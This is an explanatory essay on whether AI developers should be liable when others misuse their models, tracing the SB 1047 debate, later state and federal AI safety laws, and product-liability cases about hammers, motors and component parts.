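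Wiener's engine example is a good answer to anyone who thinks the maker of a general-purpose part is never responsible for later harm. But his engine is badly designed and nobody meant to crash, whereas the motor in Ng's guided bomb and the Mustang in Ball's bank heist work perfectly and are used by people who intend harm or crime. To apply the example to SB 1047, Wiener also needed to show that releasing a model without reasonable safeguards against criminals is a kind of careless design, which he took for granted in the interview.

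### Ng's motor law and the bill

Ng had asked his readers to imagine a law under which, "if anyone uses a motor in a harmful way, the motor manufacturer is liable". Under that law, the manufacturer is liable whenever someone does harm with a motor. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could win damages over a misused model only if the model was among the largest, the harm was on a short list of disasters, and the developer had broken one of its duties.

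A motor law modeled on SB 1047 would apply only to makers of the world's most powerful motors. They would have to test whether their motors made certain catastrophes much easier to cause, and take reasonable precautions if so. The state could sue a maker that did neither. Complying might be a nuisance, but it would not require anyone to make tiny motors.

Ng described the bill more cautiously than his imaginary law, writing that the "hazardous capability" label "may" make developers "potentially liable". The bill's spring text gave him some grounds for worry, especially the limited duty exemption, which required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A coalition of critics went further in June, when the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) described this exemption as a requirement to guarantee, before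 training began, that nobody could misuse a model.

That was a misreading, because the test was one of reasonableness and a developer that failed it could still release its model with safeguards. But the developer of the world's most capable model would have found it hard to rule out much in advance, so the exemption helped least the companies the bill mainly concerned. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an amendment softened the test to "provide reasonable assurance", and legislators then removed the exemption in June. Ng could fairly call the standard he read demanding and unclear, but a developer could meet it with enough care, so the motor comparison doesn't hold.

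### Did the bill add liability?

On July 1, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the liability SB 1047 would create was "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. Existing law, he argued, lets anyone who has been hurt sue any developer over any model. SB 1047, he wrote, would let only the Attorney General sue, and only if the model cost more than $100 million to train, the developer had neglected its safety duties, and a catastrophe had followed.

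Even so, it would have added to existing liability, since victims kept their right to sue. The last condition was also wrong. Wiener had explained in his own May letter that the Attorney General could stop a release that posed an imminent threat, before any catastrophe. Fines did not depend on actual or imminent harm until the August amendments.

In its August 2 reply, a16z argued that the bill plainly did create new liability. It pointed to the bill's long list of duties, including audits for which the industry had no agreed measures of safety. The firm said that the fines and possible court orders to delete a model went well beyond existing tort law. It added that even strict product liability begins only when a company sells or distributes a defective product, while SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers that never sold anything.

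All of this applies to the duties to test and disclose, which were new, but much less to liability for carelessness. If a careless developer's model had helped someone poison a reservoir in 2024, the victims could already have sued for negligence, and the bill would have let the state sue as well. The tool argument is about whether makers should ever be liable for what other people do, and SB 1047 would have changed that liability less than a16z suggested.

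How much less depends on how those negligence suits would have gone, and Wiener tended to blur the difference between being open to a lawsuit and being likely to lose one. In May he had acknowledged that nobody knew how courts would rule. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, was more confident. Marcus reported in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that Ramakrishnan thought the bill mostly clarified a duty developers already had, which was valuable because tort law can't deter people who don't know that it applies to them. If he was right, developers would have felt a heavier burden even though the underlying rule was old, because companies that had never worried about negligence would have started to.

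a16z's letter makes one objection to disclosure itself, which is rare among the critics. At that time, the bill required a senior officer to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm expected lawyers to advise officers to list every danger they could think of, however unlikely, until the lists were too long to be useful. It cited research finding that financial analysts make worse decisions once companies disclose more than a certain amount. The final text dropped the perjury penalty, though a company afraid of a lawsuit could still have padded its reports.

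### Who decides what is reasonable

Piper began her interview by asking Wiener what an "unreasonable risk" is and who decides. He answered that the bill was "light-touch" and that people are already judged under negligence law on whether they acted reasonably. He didn't say who decides. Under negligence law a judge or jury does, usually after something has gone wrong, and this worried Ng in his later letter. Y Combinator had complained that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges". According to a16z, the only explanation of "reasonable assurance" in the text before August was that it didn't mean full or practical certainty. The firm granted that lawsuits might eventually settle the meaning, but said that by then developers would have spent the most important years of AI development guessing.

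Wiener thought the bill made it easier for developers to guess what care the law required. The Civil Code requires ordinary care without elaborating, while SB 1047 named the harms that mattered and referred developers to industry practice and to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Representative Lofgren had objected that the necessary standards did not exist yet. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered on August 11 that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that legislators who wait for complete clarity never pass anything.

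Hindsight is a danger in negligence cases, because a precaution that nobody thought of before an attack can look obvious afterward. But developers faced that danger with or without SB 1047, so defeating the bill didn't remove it. Critics who find it intolerable have to ask for a law that reduces existing liability, as Ball did the following year.

Months earlier, Wiener had also explained why he didn't want to rely on existing law. In Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, the interviewer suggested that AI companies were already limiting their models for fear of lawsuits. Wiener replied that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what they were doing, and that some took safety less seriously than others. Because a lawsuit comes too late for people killed in a catastrophe, his reply is a better argument for mandatory testing than for damages.

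### Explosives, cars, search engines and bazookas

The day after Ng published his motor letter, Marcus, another supporter, compared AI to explosives, which have both good and bad uses, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. Governments restrict which explosives companies can make and who can buy them, and they have rules about distribution and reporting.

Unlike the engine in Wiener's comparison, dynamite is an example of a useful product whose maker has duties because of other people's crimes. Rules about who may buy it exist largely because some buyers would misuse it, but a manufacturer that follows the rules doesn't have to pay for every bombing. The comparison can't establish that AI models are more like dynamite than like motors. Wiener had written in May that no existing model had the capabilities the bill covered, and that the next generation probably wouldn't either.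 On his account, the bill would have required developers to check whether their models had those capabilities.

Marcus also asked who pays if the developer doesn't. If an attacker uses a company's model to do $500 million of damage and the law excuses the company, the victims or the taxpayers bear the loss. Marcus compared Ng's position to that of factories that once spewed toxic chemicals at the public's expense, and joked that he would ask his insurance company to cover the first half billion dollars of anything stupid he did. He was less fair in accusing Ng of wanting an "absolute free pass" for AI, since Ng wanted to regulate applications.

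Piper used two comparisons with opposite implications for liability. Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature* begins with someone who builds a car far more dangerous than other cars and sells it without safety testing. If people die, the builder will probably have to pay damages. Piper then turns to a search engine. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over material that other people wrote.

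The search engine may be the best analogy the critics had, though they seldom used it. It is as general-purpose as a hammer, and its owner mostly isn't held responsible for what it helps criminals find. But a chatbot writes its own answer instead of leading people to what others have written. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) makes this distinction between traditional search and Google's AI overviews, the summaries that now appear with search results. Overviews rewrite other people's words much as a newspaper article does, so the reason for protecting search applies poorly to them. The post is about inaccurate summaries, but the same distinction would matter if a model wrote out the steps of an attack.

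In an online discussion soon after Wiener introduced the bill, one commenter objected that chainsaw makers don't have to prove anything about the risk of misuse. Another replied that selling bazookas is illegal because a buyer might use one for its obvious purpose. On this view, no single rule covers all tools, so we have to find out whether a given model is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. The bill's definition of hazardous capability was one way to do that.

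The first commenter wasn't persuaded. He argued that computer-controlled milling machines, printers and laser cutters make whatever the user tells them to, and that their manufacturers don't answer for users who deliberately bypass a safety switch. But he mentioned an exception: printers, scanners and image-editing programs check for US currency. This example helps the supporters more than the bazooka does. A printer is an ordinary general-purpose tool, and counterfeiting is entirely the user's crime, yet manufacturers build in an inexpensive check against this especially harmful use. The check is imperfect, and as the commenter noted, people can get open software without it, but it shows that a tool with many legitimate uses can still have a safeguard against a particular illegitimate one.

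### Bengio's answer to Li

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was among the bill's most prominent supporters. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. A week later, Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered Li's Fortune article in the same magazine. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's article.

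Li had complained that no developer can predict every use of its model. Bengio didn't dispute that, but argued that companies shouldn't be allowed to "grade their own homework" on safety, since nobody accepts this from makers of medicines, aircraft or food. The bill would require developers to assess their own risks and run basic tests, much as leading companies had already promised the White House they would. It would make these steps mandatory, even for less careful competitors. Bengio added that safety rules are routine for cars, electrical appliances and houses.

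Ng could have accepted most of Bengio's examples. He had said that regulators can work out what makes a blender safe, and a blender is an electrical appliance. Medicines, cars and houses are finished products too. The examples show that it is normal to regulate dangerous products before they hurt anyone. To justify regulating an AI model before anyone has built a product with it, Bengio also needed evidence that testers can find dangers in the model itself.

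### Would developers stop publishing their models?

Li had also warned that the bill's shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because programmers wouldn't build on a model that might be shut down. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". But a16z's lawyers read the July text as applying that limit only to modified copies, not to original models. Careful drafting could settle this dispute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes amendments that confined key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

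The fear of liability was harder to address. Piper told Wiener that many programmers relied on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta gave away, and worried that Meta would become too cautious to release more. Wiener answered with the shutdown amendment and another that ended the original developer's responsibility once someone else had changed a model enough. Neither would have helped Meta if a criminal had downloaded Llama and cheaply removed its safeguards. Wiener's letter in May said that a developer who found a hazardous capability in an open model would have to install reasonable safeguards. But as Ng had pointed out, nobody knew how to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, so the only reasonable precaution for a dangerous model might have been not to publish it.

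Bengio wrote that he had supported open source all his life, but not as an end in itself. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to produce child pornography on a massive scale. The terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could no longer take the model back. He thought developers of much more capable models would have to do more to comply than forbid illegal use in their terms of service, and that the public should decide how much risk to accept rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

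Lofgren had predicted that open releases would stop, and the supporters' best reply was that some of them should. That reply doesn't address her worry about harmless models. A company unsure how a court will judge its tests may keep a safe model private along with the dangerous ones, and Wiener's amendments gave such companies only limited reassurance.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supported the bill, thought it much too weak. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argued that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Like Ng, he started from the fact that nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe. Ng had concluded that developers shouldn't be held responsible for failing to do the impossible, but Weil thought a law requiring only the known precautions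 would leave too much of the danger in place.

His reason was economic. A company that doesn't pay for the risks it creates passes the cost to other people, so it takes too many risks. Negligence law only partly corrects this, because victims have to prove that the developer left out a precaution it should have taken. Suppose a new safety technique would cost $20 million and reduce the expected damage from a model by $50 million. If no other company has tried the technique, a court is unlikely to find the developer careless for skipping it, so the developer can save the $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage whether or not it was careless, so using the technique leaves it $30 million better off. Weil wanted developers to ask what would make their models safe, rather than just what the rules required.

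Weil found support in the old legal doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. Courts apply it when an activity is uncommon and poses a serious, foreseeable risk even if everyone is careful. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations was uncommon. Weil expected courts to hesitate to apply the doctrine to software, but he thought it fit any system that could plausibly do $500 million of damage and that no one knew how to make safe.

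Strict liability works only if the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion that causes a $500 billion disaster goes bankrupt and leaves nine-tenths of the loss to others, so it still has too little reason to be careful. Weil therefore wanted developers of hazardous models to carry insurance, partly because an insurer would also judge whether to go ahead, and more cautiously. He also wanted courts to award large punitive damages in smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been likely. He thought the bill was wrong to tie its fines to the cost of training a model, because that cost is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

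Weil replied to the objection that all this would stifle innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable to build. This is true only if the developer collects most of the benefits. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and learns from it that a mole needs urgent attention gets help worth far more than $20. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but collects only a fraction of the benefits may hold back a model that would have been worth having. This is a stronger version of Ng's point about tiny motors, and Weil doesn't address it in his article.

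Strict liability does, however, resolve the complaint that juries would decide years later what had been reasonable, because liability would no longer depend on how careful the developer had been. The critics who found "reasonable" too vague would hardly have welcomed strict liability instead.

Even Weil didn't propose Ng's motor law. He wanted strict liability at least for harm from building systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable behavior. That description better fits a model that goes wrong than one that obeys a criminal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with him, notes that he is most concerned about people outside any deal between a developer and its customers, and treats deliberate misuse as a separate problem. Similarly, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a later Rhode Island bill, S0358, would apply a standard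 close to strict liability when a covered model injures someone who wasn't using it.

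## Positions between immunity and liability

Most of the laws and serious proposals since the veto of SB 1047 fall between the immunity Midha wanted for developers and the strict liability Weil wanted. They don't make a developer pay for every crime someone commits with its model, but they require developers to take precautions against misuse, or at least to tell the public which precautions they take.

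### Newsom's two objections

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He also rejected the view that a single state should not deal with these risks. He did not compare AI models to tools or discuss liability in the message.

He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

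Only the complaint about context resembles Ng's claim that safety depends on the application. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, then models themselves can be dangerous, and a legislature should worry about the small ones too. A law that satisfied both complaints might well have covered more companies than SB 1047, while most critics wanted it to cover fewer.

Looking at context would also do little about the misuse that worried Wiener, since someone who wants to make a nerve agent can ask at home, using the same general chatbot that other people ask for recipes.

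Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he didn't say whom he meant by bad actors. He was repeating part of the tool argument if he meant only the criminals, but agreeing with Wiener if he also meant careless developers.

### Disclosure without liability for misuse

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the largest models, and the group published its report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, that Newsom had signed the bill.

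SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to StateScoop. In a safety framework, a company explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, and companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to disclose more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). So Newsom accepted a size-based threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

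SB 53 dropped much of SB 1047. It doesn't forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, whereas under the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 they would only have had to disclose whether they could. Developers choose what to promise in the frameworks they publish, but they must keep those promises, and the state can penalize them if they don't.

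Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a cheap safeguard, and a customer then uses the developer's model to help make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Under SB 53, the developer has to report the incident, but it owes nothing merely because the attack happened. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer promised the safeguard in its framework, but there may be nothing to penalize if the framework never mentioned it. The victims' families can still sue for negligence, as they could before SB 53, and a published promise that the developer ignored would help them in court.

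New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) would treat this developer in much the same way. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the transparency provisions of the three laws as substantially identical. The laws differ on audits and on who can go to court, as the law firms DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini explain:

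| Law | In force from | Independent audits | Lawsuits under the law itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Not required | Attorney General, for civil penalties; employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Not required | Private suits expressly barred |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General only; private suits expressly barred |

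Since the published documents are open to everyone, DLA Piper suggests that the three states may together be setting a national standard.

A company can comply with SB 53 without revealing much. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

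### Who checks the developers

Companies still assess themselves under SB 53, a practice Bengio had complained about. The July 2025 amendments would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. New York's legislators dropped audits from the RAISE Act because of industry opposition, according to the newsletter Transformer, which Miller (2026) quotes in *It's just a bill*.

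The trade groups explained that there were hardly any auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three other groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no settled procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. That was a fair description, but waiting won't necessarily help, because few firms will learn to audit AI models until someone has to hire them.

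Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first law in the country to require audits of frontier AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor, give the auditor access to its records and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company could pass even if its framework never mentioned a safeguard against nerve agents.

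Bullock considers the Illinois provisions well designed but expects them to work badly. Companies will pay their own auditors, so auditors who want business will compete to cause the least trouble. The state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. He thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something goes wrong would then discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything. If he is right, audits can't fully replace liability, because they depend on the threat of lawsuits to keep them rigorous.

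California's approach is voluntary. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. According to a summary of the bill on CalMatters, the state could remove an auditor who broke the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for a more expert class of auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

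If the developer in the nerve agent case had undergone an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, a court would treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the families' lawsuit. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but the families could still argue that the developer was careless. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make the developer liable.

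The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, feared that this would make audits compulsory in practice, because a company without one would look careless in court. It wanted the bill to say that skipping an audit could not by itself prove negligence, but the enacted text has no such clause. If the group is right, SB 813 will pressure developers through ordinary negligence law without ordering them to do anything.

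Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted much more than voluntary audits. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he compared AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would impose a far heavier duty than anything in SB 53, but it wouldn't make developers liable for misuse, just as an aircraft regulator can ground an unsafe plane without making the manufacturer pay for hijackings.

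### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's 2025 plan, licensed private bodies would write safety standards and check that participating developers followed them. Developers could choose whether to join. In exchange, a developer that stayed certified would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse unless it had been grossly negligent or worse.

Under Ball's scheme, the families in the nerve agent case can't recover damages from a certified developer that overlooked the safeguard through ordinary carelessness. They can sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have enough money to compensate 150 families. A certified developer would probably lose its protection if it knew that customers were trying to make nerve agents and ignored the warnings. A developer that never joined the scheme would face the usual negligence suit.

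Under Ball's scheme, victims give up a legal claim, and in return the public gets standards that apply before anyone is hurt. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how strict the private bodies are. Developers who can choose among several will be tempted to choose the most lenient. Bullock has the same worry about auditors in Illinois, but a company that picks a bad auditor there can still lose a negligence suit. Ball's scheme removes most of that risk, so it relies heavily on the government to revoke the licenses of lax bodies.

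California nearly tried something like this. SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would have had what the law firm Pillsbury describes as an affirmative defense, which the developer has to prove but which can defeat a claim even if the victim's account is true. The defense would have applied if the product was certified at the time of the injury, according to a staff analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 813*. The only part of this protection left in the bill Newsom signed was the clause about audits as evidence.

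### The Illinois shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have offered protection on easier terms. Under the bill, a developer could not be held liable for "critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. The bill set no minimum level of safety, and a developer could also qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency test its models.

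A harm was critical if a model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack directed by a human would therefore have fallen outside the shield.

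The shield would have covered the nerve agent attack. A developer that was careless but not reckless would have owed the families of the 150 dead nothing, provided it had met the conditions. If the same attack had killed 50 people and hurt nobody else, the shield would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence. SB 3444 thus reduced developers' responsibility specifically for the worst disasters, where SB 1047 would have increased it.

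OpenAI backed the bill at first. A company spokesperson said its approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities, where fault typically doesn't matter. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection in return for very little.

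Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about SB 3444 because the question, as Wisor described it, was about exempting companies altogether, while the bill offered conditional protection.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support SB 3444's liability protection and had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing a condition of the liability protection and did not otherwise require it. Without the protection, almost nothing in the bill would have been left. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the auditing bill that became law. The Senate extended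 SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### A federal bar on state penalties

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, contains the broadest version of the tool argument in any of these proposals. It recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The clause has no exception for reckless developers and doesn't require developers to publish a plan or pass an audit.

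The clause's reach depends on what "penalize" means. If it covers damages, the families in the nerve agent case could lose their negligence suit even against a reckless developer, but if it covers only fines, they could still sue. The same document supports the narrower reading, because it would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. The law firm Alston & Bird found the clause's intended reach unclear, while Proskauer described the clause as "something like a liability shield".

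A narrow reading might allow even a fine. SB 1047 would have penalized a developer for failing to take care after someone else's crime caused damage. A state could argue that such a fine punishes the developer's conduct, not the criminal's. The developer would answer that there would have been no fine without the crime. Congress would have to settle this disagreement in the text of the law, because it is the same one that divided Wiener and Hildenbrand.

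The framework is a set of recommendations, so it doesn't bind the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the draft Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says they wanted comments before introducing the bill. In place of state rules, the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had kept its promises.

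In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. It exempts generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He expected courts to read the block too broadly, and he found the draft unclear on what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its safeguards inadequate. The draft would also protect auditors from liability, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. That protection would give auditors less reason to be strict.

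### Complaints about disclosure from both sides

People who want more liability complain that disclosure doesn't compensate victims or their families. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* makes this complaint about Illinois's SB 315. Its title could mislead readers, because the law creates no new right to sue but leaves in place the older law that people already suing AI companies rely on. The complaint is strongest where that older law is uncertain, because a state that passes only a disclosure law leaves victims to find out in court whether a developer owed them anything.

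Opponents object that even light duties fall on the technology rather than its use. In its comments on SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce called AI a general-purpose technology and argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Business Software Alliance wanted legislators to decide which uses needed outside checks before creating a class of checkers. In its framework, the White House opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and preferred to rely on existing agencies that know their sectors.

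Regulating AI by sector applies Ng's argument about motors and blenders to government, and it is sensible for many applications. A health agency knows more about medical assistants than a general AI commission would. But the customer in the nerve agent case uses a general chatbot and doesn't belong to any sector. Unless somebody examines that chatbot, the police may be the first agency to deal with him.

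Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, answered with his own examples. According to the Daily Herald, he said that cars, electricity and air travel all brought great benefits and real risks, and that the government built safeguards for each without banning it. Electricity is a good comparison because it is as general-purpose as a motor, but most of its safeguards protect people from shocks and fires, not from criminals who use it. Air travel supports his argument better, because airports screen passengers for weapons.

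On June 12, 2026, three months after the White House framework, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. It was worried about what the model could do in cyberattacks, though people disagreed about how serious the problem was. Bullock writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock objected mainly that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that Anthropic got no due process.

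## What the law asks of makers of hammers, motors and other ordinary goods

Hildenbrand wrote that Stanley is not held responsible for an assault with a hammer, but Wiener said that engine makers are held responsible for some car crashes. Both had a point, because courts treat a flaw in a product differently from a crime that someone commits with a product that has no flaw. SB 1047 dealt with a case between the two, in which a criminal takes advantage of something the maker could have fixed. Courts have reached different results in such cases, depending largely on what the maker should have expected and how much control it had.

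### The hammer that chipped

Benjamin Dunham, an Illinois farmer, was lying under his tractor, tapping a steel pin into a coupling, when a chip flew off the edge of his hammer and blinded his right eye. He had used the hammer for about 11 months. A jury awarded him $50,000 against the manufacturer and the wholesaler, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the award in *Dunham v. Vaughan & Bushnell* (1969).

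Metallurgists for both sides found no flaw in the hammer's forging, but said that use hardens the steel and makes a hammer more likely to chip. The court explained that a product is defective if it is dangerous because it fails to perform as people would reasonably expect, given its nature and purpose. People would be surprised if a new hammer chipped but not if a very old one did, so the jury had to decide what to expect of an 11-month-old hammer sold as "best quality". The defendants suggested that Dunham had chosen the wrong kind of hammer for the job, but the court saw nothing extraordinary in how he had used it.

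Dunham didn't have to prove anyone was careless, because the liability was strict. It applied even to the wholesaler, which had never opened the box. So a hammer maker can face a heavier burden for defects than SB 1047 would have placed on AI developers, who would have had to take reasonable care. The jury also decided after the accident how long a hammer should last, the kind of judgment in hindsight that worried Ng.

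If Dunham had instead attacked a neighbor with the hammer and it had held together, it would have performed as people expect a hammer to, so the neighbor would have had no defect to complain about. Hildenbrand was right about that case. His other example, Smith & Wesson, is weaker evidence about makers in general, because Congress gave gun makers a special immunity in 2005.

### The motor in the meat grinder

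A California case closely resembles Ng's motor example. Yong Lee and In Hak Lee bought a market in Downey that came with a meat grinder. In January 1979 the grinder caught and crushed Yong Lee's right hand, and she lost the hand and part of her forearm. The Lees sued several companies, including the maker of the grinder's electric motor. They argued that her injuries would have been less severe if the motor had stopped at once when she turned it off, and that the manufacturer could have added a brake or a clutch.

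In *Lee v. Electric Motor Division* (1985), the California Court of Appeal cleared the motor maker without a trial. The motor was an ordinary off-the-shelf model. William Lasar, the engineer who led the grinder's design, had testified that "a motor is a motor" and that he told the supplier what he wanted and never asked for advice. The Lees, who sued, conceded that a narrower opening or a safety device would have prevented the accident, which suggested that his company was responsible. The court thought the maker of the finished product was in the best position to guard against dangers that arise once a sound part is inside it. It also rejected a duty to warn, because anyone can see that a motor takes a moment to stop.

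In *Curry v. Louis Allis Co* (1981), the Illinois Appellate Court cleared the maker of a motor that was badly installed and fell off a drop hammer, a machine for forging metal.

These results reflect what lawyers call the component-parts doctrine. Under this rule, the maker of a sound part is usually not liable for the finished product that another company builds with it. The California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016) quotes the standard statement of the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law. It has two exceptions. The maker of a part can be liable if:

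- the part is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm; or
- the maker substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court has adopted the same statement. The second exception came up in a Minnesota case about a motor, described in a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ. The court refused to clear the supplier because there was evidence that it had worked closely with its customer.

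The Restatement defends the rule as fair and efficient. If makers of sound parts were liable for every product built with them, they would need the expertise to check all their customers' designs, for which the customers are already responsible.

Ng was therefore right that when a blender injures someone, any liability usually falls on the blender company rather than the motor's maker. But this rule protects the motor's maker only if the motor was sound. If the motor catches fire because of bad wiring, its maker can be liable even though the blender company chose and installed it. Wiener made roughly the same point about engines.

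### Valves, matches and foundry dust

A second California case tested whether a maker is responsible for foreseeable dangers from other companies' products. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967 and died nearly 40 years later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued two companies that had supplied the ship's valves and pumps. The asbestos he breathed came from insulation and replacement parts made by other companies, but his family argued that the suppliers could have foreseen that such materials would be used with their equipment.

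In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers on both strict liability and negligence. It held that being able to foresee a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Otherwise, the court suggested, match manufacturers would have to warn people about lighting dynamite, and asbestos plaintiffs would next sue the makers of saws used to cut insulation.

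A manufacturer can still be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. For the first exception, the court cited an earlier case about power tools whose only use was grinding metal with abrasive discs. The toxic dust came from the discs and the metal, but the tools' motion released it. For the second, it cited a case about a company that designed a factory bin for a particular spot, where a worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in a rotating shaft.

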